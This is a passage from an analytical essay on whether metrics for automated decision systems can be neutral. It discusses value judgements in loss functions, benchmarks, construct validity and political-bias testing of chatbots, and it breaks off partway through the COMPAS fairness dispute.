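Sterkenburg suggests treating the loss function as part of stating the problem. Once someone has said which mistakes matter and how much, the developer faces a separate question about how to learn from the data, which epistemic reasons can largely answer. But this does little to make the success metric neutral, because the metric is part of the statement of the problem, and someone must still make a value judgement at that earlier stage to choose *k*.

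Sterkenburg also accepts that the boundary is blurred in practice. LeCun and colleagues could not train their network to minimise the number of misread digits, because their method needed a measure that changes smoothly as the network changes. They used the average squared error. Sterkenburg points out that the goal of accuracy did not require this particular measure, and concludes that non-epistemic judgements are unavoidable when people turn theory into working programs. He leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values.

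A formula chosen for convenience can still have ethical consequences. Suppose the benefits office trained software to estimate how much money it owed each claimant. Squared error would count one mistake of £1,000 as heavily as a hundred mistakes of £100, since 1,000² is a hundred times 100². Developers might choose squared error because it is easy to compute, but claimants could reasonably ask whether it weighs their losses correctly.

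### When "value-laden" is trivially true

Much of this disagreement depends on what "value-laden" means. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four ways in which non-epistemic values can bear on a choice:

- **Cause:** somebody's values influenced the choice. In 2015 the US National Institutes of Health, concerned that research had neglected females, encouraged scientists to analyse their data by sex. Scientists who follow the policy make choices that those values shaped, even if they know nothing about the reasons for it.
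- **Effect:** the choice helps or harms something people care about. Ward imagines a city whose new pickleball courts set residents quarrelling, which damages the community although nobody intended it.
- **Motive:** the person made the choice because of a value.
- **Justification:** a value provides a good reason for the choice, whether or not it was the person's motive.

Almost every automated decision system is value-laden in its causes and effects, but knowing this doesn't help the office decide whether to buy B or C. The claim about motives is more informative but often false. A developer who ranks systems by accuracy because the software does so by default may have no moral or political motive.

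The claim about justification is the one that matters for success metrics. Anyone who says that B is the better system has to justify a value for *k*, at least roughly, and the audit doesn't provide that justification. No value for *k* is needed to report that B missed six errors and caused 76 needless checks, although the inspectors' definition of an error may still need defending.

Ward discusses the reply to such arguments that a scientist could always settle an open choice by tossing a coin. If the benefits office chose among its three systems this way, no value would have motivated its choice of one over the others. But if the toss selected B, the 51 extra people with sound applications who faced a check could still ask why the office had not used C, and the office could not offer the coin toss as a reason.

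## The case that deciding what to count is an exercise of power

Many people who build AI systems now accept that measuring them involves value judgements. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind write that evaluation is never neutral, because somebody has to decide what to evaluate, how to measure it and which results are good enough. Some critics make the stronger claim that these decisions help some people govern others. For example, when the benefits office defines a "serious error", it decides which claimants will have to account for themselves, while claimants have no similar power to define what counts as an error by the office.

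In *Toward Accountability*, the technology researcher danah boyd (2017) makes the claim very broadly: "all of this is political", from how people collect, clean and store data to which questions they ask of it. The historians and sociologists behind the idea give a more complicated account, in which the people who insisted on numbers were often in a weak position.

### Numbers as a defence against distrust

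*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) argues that officials and professionals adopt strict rules of calculation when outsiders don't trust their judgement. Tax is its simplest example. Governments write volumes of tax rules because many citizens would plead hardship if they were just asked to pay a fair share, and people would soon suspect favouritism if experts decided what each person owed. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's opinion, but regulators wanted standard figures and the accountants largely lost.

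Porter's main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. A 1936 law required the Corps to show that the benefits of any flood-control project would exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent representatives to Congress to question the Corps's sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. The Corps also competed with the Bureau of Reclamation, a government agency that built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, and a presidential directive assigned it to the agency whose purpose, flood control or irrigation, had the larger benefits. The agencies measured benefits differently, got contradictory results and fought in public for more than a decade. Officials concluded that they needed uniform methods, which left each agency less free to plan as it liked.

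Porter describes the influence of economists who do these calculations as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". Others accept their figures because they believe the rules left the economists no choice. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's essay *The Limits of Data* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) also quotes Porter: "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." A manager at the benefits office can tell an angry applicant that the software picked the file. Letting the software choose protects the applicant from a manager who dislikes self-employed people, but it also spares the manager from defending the software's target variable.

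Standard measures can also shift power between groups of professionals. Porter describes how drug regulators used statistical tests to control companies and doctors, and how mental testing moved power from teachers to school principals. Mental testing also partly eased parents' suspicions that a school was holding their child back.

### What categories leave out

Before anyone can count things, someone has to decide which of them are of the same kind. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this inescapable and call it "not bad, but dangerous".

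Nguyen retells one of their examples. The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to record causes of death, has separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment. For falls in the countryside, it has one category for cliffs and another for everything else, including trees and haystacks. A health ministry that relies on these records can study nursing home accidents in detail but can't count the farm workers who died falling off haystacks.

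Once a category is in a database, people easily forget that somebody had to apply it. Bowker and Star imagine two clerks entering medical records. One thinks of abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other enters it as a routine procedure. A third person who later counts abortions for a court case may not know that the two sets of records differ.

Categories can also be worth fighting for. Bowker and Star recount how American psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as an illness after gay and lesbian advocates lobbied them. They also describe nurses who wanted hospitals to count their work, which hospital information systems had little room for. The nurses drew up a classification of what they do, but they had to accept other people's terms, making serious concessions about the nature and quality of their data before they could hope to get it into those systems.

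The French statistician Alain Desrosières (2014) similarly argues in *Statistics and Social Critique* that choices about what official figures count always have a political meaning, and that official statistics help to make reality as well as reflect it. By the usual international definition, unemployed people have no work, are taking active steps to find some and are available to start immediately. Officials still have to decide whether one hour of work a week counts as a job, and whether someone who is ill is available. Their answers change the unemployment total, for which voters may blame the government.

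### How a judgement comes to look objective

Nguyen describes how deciding what to count can be an exercise of power even when officials have no hidden motives. Data are useful because people who have never met can combine and compare them. Institutions therefore record what many people can record in the same way, and leave out whatever requires local knowledge to understand.

Nguyen gives each student's essay a letter grade and long comments that take account of what the student was trying to do. A law school can average thousands of grades but not the comments. Land measurement once depended on context too. A "hide" was the amount of land needed to sustain an average family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish in the river and what happened in a drought. Anyone can measure an acre, which is why distant administrators preferred acres, even though an acre may be fertile or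 useless.

The benefits office's software would have the same limitation. A caseworker may know that a claimant left out a payslip because she was in hospital, but if the database has only a box for "error found", ticking it doesn't record the reason. The caseworker may be able to add the reason in a notes field, but nobody includes the notes in the totals.

What remains is objective in the narrow sense that different people following the procedure will get about the same result. Nguyen points out that this is not the same as accuracy. Many places treat a blood alcohol level of 0.08% as proof of drunk driving. Some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it, but any police officer with a breathalyser can apply the rule. Porter's history suggests why people might accept an inaccurate rule. Drivers who distrust the police may prefer it to an officer's opinion.

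*Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026), describes how careful arithmetic can hide a value judgement made early on, much as laundering hides where money came from. In 1948, a cost-benefit analysis for US national parks valued a visitor's enjoyment at 12.5 cents a day. Analysts could estimate the profits of local shops fairly objectively, but somebody had to choose the 12.5 cents. Cost-benefit analyses also need a discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit is worth if it arrives later. Spending $1,000 to get $1,100 back next year is worthwhile at a rate of 5% but not at 20%, and economists don't agree on the right rate.

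The other method is to replace a complicated goal with a proxy that people can measure objectively. One of Nguyen's students suggested weight loss as an objective measure of getting healthy. Scales measure weight objectively, but using weight to stand for health is a value judgement.

The benefits office's figure for the cost of a check works like the 12.5 cents. An auditor could find the figure, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue. But if the office announces only System B's net benefit, few people will realise that somebody put a price on an applicant's lost afternoon, or that a higher price would have favoured System C.

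Nguyen's most serious example comes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The US State Department's reports on human trafficking judged progress by how many sex traffickers a country convicted. Countries that reduce poverty usually reduce trafficking, which leaves them fewer traffickers to convict, so they could appear to be failing. US officials chose a measure that came to dominate how people judged other countries' efforts.

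Nguyen accepts that large-scale data works well for things that stay the same in different settings, that people can count mechanically and that involve no value judgement. Antibiotics are an example, because they work in much the same way in most human bodies and researchers can check whether the bacteria have gone. The success of a benefits office is much further from meeting these conditions.

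### What machine learning researchers reward

The researchers who develop these methods have their own measures of success. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property the writers presented as desirable. In total, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

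| What the 100 papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Valued performance | 96% |
| Valued generalisation (working on new data or tasks) | 89% |
| Valued efficiency | 84% |
| Mentioned no societal need | 68% |
| Rigorously linked the work to a societal need | 4% |
| Mentioned no potential negative effects | 98% |

None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons, although the team had specifically looked for such values. Two people independently coded 40% of the papers. They made the same decision about a value 87% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance.

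Birhane and colleagues also argue that researchers define the leading values in ways that concentrate power. Researchers usually measure performance as the average over all predictions, so groups with few examples in the data have little influence on the score. Very large data sets favour organisations that can afford to collect and process them. Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued using few resources, and many presented efficiency as a way to build something bigger. Over the same decade, the share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%.

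The counts are good evidence of what influential researchers chose to praise before 2020, but weaker evidence about power. A paper on the mathematics of optimisation may have no reason to mention justice, and a more efficient method can help a small laboratory even if its inventors only wanted to build larger models. Companies' growing share of authors fits the argument, but companies may simply have hired researchers who were already successful.

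A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a metric for ranking AI systems by their answers. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) argue that benchmarks contribute to four of the five forms of oppression described by the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. Young distinguished oppression, in which social institutions limit people's ability to develop and express themselves, from domination, in which people are shut out of decisions.

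One is exploitation, because many researchers work to raise scores on a few tests and rich companies are best placed to profit from the results. Laboratories without much computing power and researchers who work on less widely used languages are marginalised. Even successful researchers are powerless in the sense that they compete on terms they didn't set, and users have to take the scores on trust. Most popular benchmarks test only English, and several contain disproportionately many questions about men and Western places. Branford and Kraft regard this as cultural imperialism, because one group's outlook becomes the standard for everyone.

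Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, one that nobody has to intend because it arises when many people follow normal and individually defensible practices. They also call it avoidable, a term they take from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, because powerful organisations could change the practices and have not. Some of their evidence, however, involves questionable conduct. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. The company and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release, and had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the questions.

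The argument about researchers seems the weakest part of Branford and Kraft's case. Young contrasted the powerless with professionals, and they admit that AI researchers look like professionals. Small laboratories would also struggle to compete under many other standards, because computing is expensive. Branford and Kraft reply that this disadvantage only seems unavoidable because benchmarks define progress as something that requires expensive computing. That may be partly true, but it doesn't show that losing such a competition is oppression. Their case is stronger for people whose languages the tests leave out, since a system with a high score may still serve them badly.

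### From "someone chose this" to domination

Branford and Kraft say they could also make a case that benchmarks are a form of domination, but they don't attempt it. Critics of metrics often move to that conclusion quickly. In Young's sense of the word, it would require at least three things to be true:

1. Somebody chose the measure and could have chosen a different one.
2. The choice leaves some people worse off than another choice would have.
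3. Those people had no say in the choice and can't effectively challenge it.

The first is true of the kilogram, which is not a case of domination. The second is true of choosing System B over System C, and of almost any public policy. Only the third separates domination from an ordinary decision that some people dislike. It depends on facts about appeals, elections and access to records, so studying the metric alone can't establish it.

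Predictive policing, in which software tells police where to patrol, comes close to meeting all three conditions. As boyd explains, Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to be arrested for drug offences, although they are less likely to use or sell drugs. Software trained on arrests therefore sends officers back to the neighbourhoods where they already make arrests. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, adds that the communities most affected are the least able to get the system corrected. The rule that sends people with a diabetes risk above 1.5% for testing also depends on somebody's choice and affects groups differently, but patients can normally refuse a test. Calling both systems political, as boyd's broad claim would, leaves out whether people can refuse, which is the difference that matters most to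 them.

The origin of a measure doesn't determine whether it is good. Counting convictions would measure trafficking poorly even if victims had proposed it, because the number can fall when things improve. Desrosières likewise denies that the history of unemployment statistics makes unemployment any less real.

One of his examples shows that an accurate measure can leave a political question open. Around 1990, France planned steep rises in cigarette prices to discourage smoking. Because unions and employers used the consumer price index in wage negotiations, there was a proposal to remove tobacco from it. After protests, the statisticians published one index with tobacco and one without, and left managers and unions to decide which to use. Both indexes could be correct, but statisticians could not discover from them whether smokers' wages should rise with the price of cigarettes.

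Knowing where data came from still helps an analyst see where to look for mistakes. Studying arrest records can't uncover crimes that police never looked for, but an analyst who knows how police collected the records will at least know that those crimes are missing.

### Who gains when people count

Officials can exercise power by refusing to count as well as by counting, even though refusal may seem like a way to resist them. Porter describes in *Our touching faith in numbers* how President Trump realised that he could lower the measured number of Covid-19 cases by testing fewer people. Unidentified carriers might then infect others, but the curve of measured cases would dip for a while.

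Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein argue in *Data Feminism* (2020) that "what gets counted counts". Institutions tend to collect data that serve their own purposes, and may neglect harms to people with little power. One of their examples is María Salguero, who has mapped killings of women in Mexico from news reports because official records were inadequate. D'Ignazio and Klein object both to how powerful institutions count people and to their failure to count some harms.

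Racial categories can be used to discriminate or to reduce discrimination. The apartheid government in South Africa classified people by race, which, boyd notes, split up families whose children were darker than their parents. But boyd also describes a method for reducing racial bias in hiring software that requires developers to collect sensitive data about applicants. An employer that refuses to record race can't easily sort applicants by it, but nobody can easily show that its software discriminates.

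Common measures can also help weaker groups hold stronger ones to account. Desrosières, following Porter, argues that statistics can be a "tool of weakness". Established elites often don't need numbers because people accept their position as natural, while those who want to challenge it need a way to make injustice visible. Desrosières adds that these challengers often come from the educated middle class, whose members have the skills to build a statistical argument. For years France's largest union confederation published its own price index to rival the official one. Bruno, Didier and Vitale (2014) call such campaigns "statactivism", and their collection, *Statactivism*, includes studies of protests over prices in Guadeloupe and campaigns for gender equality.

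A claimants' group could likewise use the benefits office's records to show that System B is six times as likely to flag self-employed applicants as others, but only if the office had recorded who was self-employed and whom it had flagged. If each caseworker had chosen files by instinct, the group would have had little more than anecdotes.

Nguyen accepts that public data are powerful against bias and corruption, but thinks they have a downside. Congress, worried about favouritism in arts funding, pushed the National Endowment for the Arts towards measuring success by ticket sales. The public could understand and check ticket sales, but sales are a bad guide to which art is original, which the experts had been there to judge.

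Publishing data also helps some people more than others. New York City's education department released figures about its schools so that parents could choose between them, but boyd points out that wealthy families can pay private services to interpret the figures and may find it easier to move house. The railways and electricity companies that forced the Army Corps to explain its numbers could afford experts, and even they won few of their disputes with it.

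Desrosières concludes that an official statistic can serve as a neutral reference point between opposing groups only if legitimate democratic procedures support it. Criticism alone rarely changes an official statistic. In 2007, a group of French researchers and activists proposed a wider measure that would count people with inadequate jobs as well as those with none. Desrosières thought the idea was bold, but he also thought the group would have needed far more allies in science, politics and administration to get it adopted.

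## The case for metrics that are justified without being neutral

Showing that a metric depends on a value judgement doesn't by itself show that the metric is subjective or that choosing it is a matter of taste, though critics sometimes conclude this. The conclusion also requires that value judgements can't be correct or well reasoned, which many philosophers reject. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

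Anti-realists can reject the premise too. Constructivists think a moral judgement is correct if people would reach it by reasoning properly. Philosophers who think moral judgements express attitudes usually accept that attitudes can conflict or rest on false beliefs. Suppose an official at the benefits office judges one missed error to be as bad as *k* needless checks, and sets *k* at 1 because she thinks underpaid families soon get their money back. If the records show that most never do, she has a reason to raise *k*, and we can say so without settling whether moral facts exist.

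The office can't use realism to choose *k*, because nobody can look up the right value. The middle position only requires that people can support a value-laden metric with reasons and evidence, and that some metrics have much better support than others.

### Does the number measure the right thing?

A construct is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as need, intelligence or good teaching. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct it is used to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of things like personality, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies it to software that makes decisions about people. The paper argues that many of the harms researchers blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the numbers that stand in for it.

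Jacobs and Wallach use the example of Universal Credit, a British benefit that depends on monthly income. According to Human Rights Watch, the system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month period that began when they applied. A claimant who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could seem to earn £2,000 a month, and would then get less benefit. Both payments were real, but their sum was a bad measure of monthly income. Jacobs and Wallach point out that developers could have caught this by starting the month on different dates and checking whether the answer changed.

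That check tests reliability, which means getting similar results when the construct has stayed the same. Many US school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results, and some of these scores are very unreliable. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing, so Jacobs and Wallach also describe seven kinds of evidence for validity. The table applies them to the teachers' scores.

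| Kind of validity | Question about the scores |
|---|---|
| Face | Do they look plausible to people who know the schools? |
| Content | Do test results cover everything that matters in teaching, and does the formula combine them sensibly? |
| Convergent | Do they agree with other trustworthy measures of teaching? |
| Discriminant | Do they partly measure something else, such as how poor the pupils are? |
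| Predictive | Do they help to predict other things that go with good teaching? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers already know about good teaching? |
| Consequential | What happens to teachers and pupils when districts use them? |

Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score although her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents praised her work. This counts against the score's convergent validity, though a single case can't show how common the problem is. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. A district might therefore improve its measure by adding classroom observations to the test results, though somebody would still have to judge what good teaching is.

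### "Need for care" on four levels

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a political science framework that separates four levels of measurement. Their version is for generative AI, but it also applies to a hospital that wants to give extra care to the patients who need it most.

| Level | What it contains | "Need for care" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | How ill someone is, how much pain they are in, how much care would help, whether anyone looks after them at home |
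| Systematised concept | An explicit definition, tied to things people can observe | The number of emergency admissions that extra care could prevent over the next year |
| Measurement instrument | The procedure that produces the numbers | A formula that combines diagnoses, blood tests and answers to a questionnaire |
| Measurements | The resulting numbers | One patient scores 7 and another scores 3 |

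Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. If a hospital went straight from "need" to patients' past costs, its choice of measure would be hard to dispute, because it would never have said which kind of need the costs were meant to measure.

Writing down the definition separates criticism of the systematised concept, such as a carer's objection that the hospital's definition ignores pain, from criticism of the instrument, such as a statistician's finding that the formula counts diabetes twice. Patients can join the debate about the concept without understanding the formula, which Wallach and colleagues consider one of the framework's main advantages. In their example, researchers want to measure how often a chatbot demeans social groups, and disabled people might point out that the definition doesn't cover calling them "inspirational".

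### How often do designers check?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers validate benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

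They found that 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks rested on a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

Many designers also reused questions that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a US mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score doesn't show how well a model would handle less convenient ones.

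The review has its own measurement problems. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without submitting to a conference. A benchmark may be valid even if its designers never discuss validity, but then people who rely on its scores have little way to tell whether it is. Branford and Kraft doubt that better validation would be enough, because benchmarks have stayed influential despite their well-known flaws.

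### Can validity settle what "need" should mean?

Two doctors could agree on every fact about a hospital's patients and still disagree about who has the greatest need. One thinks it is the sickest patients. The other thinks need depends on how much extra care would help, and so puts a moderately ill patient whom regular visits could keep out of hospital ahead of a dying patient whose condition the visits wouldn't change. The hospital could build an excellent measure of need under either definition, but no correlation would show which doctor was right.

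Jacobs and Wallach accept this limit. They say that disputes between different understandings of a construct are "debates about values", and that people should have them openly instead of hiding them in mathematics. Wallach and colleagues are more optimistic, and say that every kind of validity can inform debates about the concept as well as the instrument. Evidence can narrow the disagreement. It might show that a definition leaves out something almost everybody cares about, or that the two doctors would choose nearly the same patients, in which case the hospital could leave their argument unresolved.

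Jacobs and Wallach include in consequential validity the question of what world people want to live in, but answering that question requires the same sort of value judgement as choosing between the doctors. Some measurement theorists don't think consequences belong under validity at all. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By that standard, a thermometer is still valid if an employer uses it to sack people with fevers. Under either definition of validity, the hospital needs a separate argument for preferring one doctor's definition.

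### From a concept to a metric in two steps

*Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes a way to justify a metric. It distinguishes a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, which are more specific interpretations. The first step is to ask why the concept is worth having in a particular setting and choose the conception that best serves that purpose. The second is to find measurable quantities that match the conception.

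One of their examples comes from Joachim Baumann and Michele Loi, who studied fairness in insurance. Insurance can share costs in two ways. Under risk solidarity, everyone shares the costs whatever their risk, as in many health insurance schemes. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks share only the cost of bad luck, as in car insurance.

Suppose an insurer covers two equally large groups of drivers, whose claims average £300 and £500 a year. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, everyone would pay £400 under risk solidarity, while the two groups would pay £300 and £500 under chance solidarity. An auditor who cared about risk solidarity would measure how much premiums differ and whether everyone can afford them. One who cared about chance solidarity would check whether people who pay the same premium have the same expected claims, whichever group they belong to. Only the second auditor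 would approve of premiums of £300 and £500.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's other example, about bank loans, uses John Rawls's principle that economic inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Simulations had shown that approving loans at the same rate for every group can hurt a disadvantaged group, because more of its members get loans they can't repay. Buijsman concluded that a bank should compare across groups how often it lends to people who will be unable to repay.

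This metric doesn't quite match the principle. A bank could make such loans equally often in both groups and still make them far too often, which would harm the worst-off. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp recognise that Rawls cared about how well off people are, and say that if the metric doesn't reflect this, the bank should look directly at the disadvantaged group's finances. Because the bank has said what its metric is for, critics can use evidence to show that the metric doesn't serve that purpose.

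The first step is harder to defend. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that the loan example relies on Rawls's influence rather than on an argument for his principle. They also expect that choosing between conceptions will remain difficult, and suggest that organisations at least publish which conception they used and why.

Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, break the choice into six smaller questions:

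1. How should people measure what the decision-maker gains?
2. How should they measure what the people affected gain or lose?
3. Which groups should they compare?
4. What entitles people to equal consideration?
5. Should the goal be equality or something else, such as making the worst-off group as well off as possible?
6. How much should fairness count when it conflicts with the decision-maker's goals?

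At the benefits office, the fourth question might be whether all applicants have an equal claim to avoid a check, or only those who filled in their forms correctly. The first answer would lead the office to compare how often it checks each group, and the second to compare false positive rates. Officials who had seen only a list of fairness metrics might not realise that they disagreed on this question.

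### Mixed claims and public reason

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical claim "mixed" if at least one of its terms depends on a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim, because researchers can test it with data but first have to decide what counts as well-being. "System B finds more serious errors than System C" is also mixed. Replacing the value-laden term with a neutral one often makes the claim less useful. For example, a transport ministry has little reason to care how commuters fill in a questionnaire unless their answers indicate something about how well their lives are going.

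Alexandrova thinks mixed claims can still be objective, in the sense that people with different values have good reason to trust them. She recommends that researchers state their value assumptions, check whether the conclusion holds under rival assumptions, and consult the people concerned if it doesn't. The benefits office could state that it counts any error above £200 as serious, then repeat the count with limits of £50 and £1,000. If B found more errors than C each time, a dispute about the limit wouldn't affect the claim. If C did better at £1,000, the office would have to ask claimants and others which errors do real damage.

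If consultation did not produce agreement, the office would owe an explanation to those who lost the argument. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns considers people who reject the values or standards of evidence behind an automated decision, and argues that decision-makers should justify their systems by principles that all reasonable people could accept. The office could meet this standard if it chose B because underpaid families are entitled to their money, but not if it chose B because the minister dislikes self-employed people.

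Public reason is better at excluding bad reasons than at picking a single metric. One office might set *k* at 3 to spare applicants trouble, and another at 10 because it cares more about underpaid families. Both could give reasons that a reasonable opponent would have to take seriously, yet the first would choose System C and the second System B.

### Measuring neutrality itself

Since 2025, the US government and several AI developers have tried to make political neutrality a standard for judging chatbots. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily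 see them.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then told agencies how to apply the principles. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to write them into new contracts, but sets no test or pass mark. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of their own bias tests, and Hickok (2026) criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the vendors unhappy with a draft General Services Administration contract clause, partly because of its "unbiased AI principles".

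Developers have published their own tests for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as to defend the Democrats' and the Republicans' approaches to health care, and comparing how well it helps with each. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes putting about 500 questions to a model, some of them politically slanted, and checking its answers for five faults, such as covering only one side or presenting political opinions as its own.

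Testing a model with paired requests can reveal that it writes a good essay for one party but refuses to write one for the other. The tester has to choose the pairs, however, and two sides may be enough for many American disputes but not for a country with a dozen parties in parliament. The tester also has to decide which questions have two respectable sides, because a model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would be even-handed without being truth-seeking.

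Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model can be completely neutral. Moderate views are political positions too, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They accept that people who already share values such as tolerance may be able to achieve a narrower neutrality in how they justify political principles. For everything else they propose eight approximations, some of which conflict. "Uniform neutrality" means responding the same way to everyone, whereas "reflective neutrality" means mirroring each user's own views. A model that achieved one perfectly would fail at the other whenever its users disagreed.

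Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, after deciding what kind of response they wanted to each type of question. On contested political topics, they wanted a balanced survey of views, which GPT-4o gave 99% of the time. On rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did badly on these questions because it gave a range of views on 69% of them and avoided another 17%. A tester who thought those rights were open to political debate would have given Claude a high mark for the same answers. The classification was also rough. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, sorted the answers into types, and a check of a small sample by two people found 75% agreement.

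In *Measuring the Machine*, Rebecca Johnson (2026) compares the spread of a model's answers with the answers people in different countries gave to the World Values Survey, without deciding in advance how the model ought to answer. On whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of respondents in the Netherlands. This comparison describes how the model answers, but anyone who calls it biased still has to say which country's answers, or which average of them, it should have matched.

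A tester can give reasons for choosing what to compare a chatbot's answers with. An agency buying a chatbot to answer questions from the American public has a good reason to compare its answers with the range of American opinion, and a weaker reason to use a world average. For questions about how to claim a benefit, the agency would do better to check the answers against the law.

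## Whether the fairness theorems force a value choice

Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that a system usually can't satisfy every fairness metric at once, so a court or a benefits office will usually have to choose between them. The proofs don't by themselves establish that this choice must be a value judgement, though many people conclude that it must. The modern debate began with a tool for predicting crime.

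### The dispute over COMPAS

US courts use COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on factors such as earlier arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica argued in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

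ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched court records for later arrests. The table shows the results from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. "Reoffended" means that police arrested the person again within two years, and "flagged" means a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
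|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than Black defendants.

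Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica's own table supports this, with rates of 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Other researchers defended the tool because it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the same data and found that Northpointe and these researchers were right about precision (the share of flagged defendants who reoffended) and calibration, and that ProPublica was right about error rates.

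The two sides divided the same number of people by different totals. The 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly flagged were 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but 37% of the Black defendants it flagged.

Critics also said that a score of 5 was too low to count as a prediction of crime. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false flag. However, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the reporters had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in their data set. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%, which also affects precision, but hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

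Chouldechova shows how a gap in error rates could affect defendants. If a flag added 30 days in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would spend an average of about 13 extra days there and white defendants about seven. A court that looked only at precision would not notice this difference.

### Why precision and error rates conflict

Chouldechova proved that a gap of some kind was unavoidable. The proof uses four quantities for each group:

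- *p*: the base rate (the share who reoffend)
- PPV, or positive predictive value: another name for precision (the share of flags that are correct)
- FNR: the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed)
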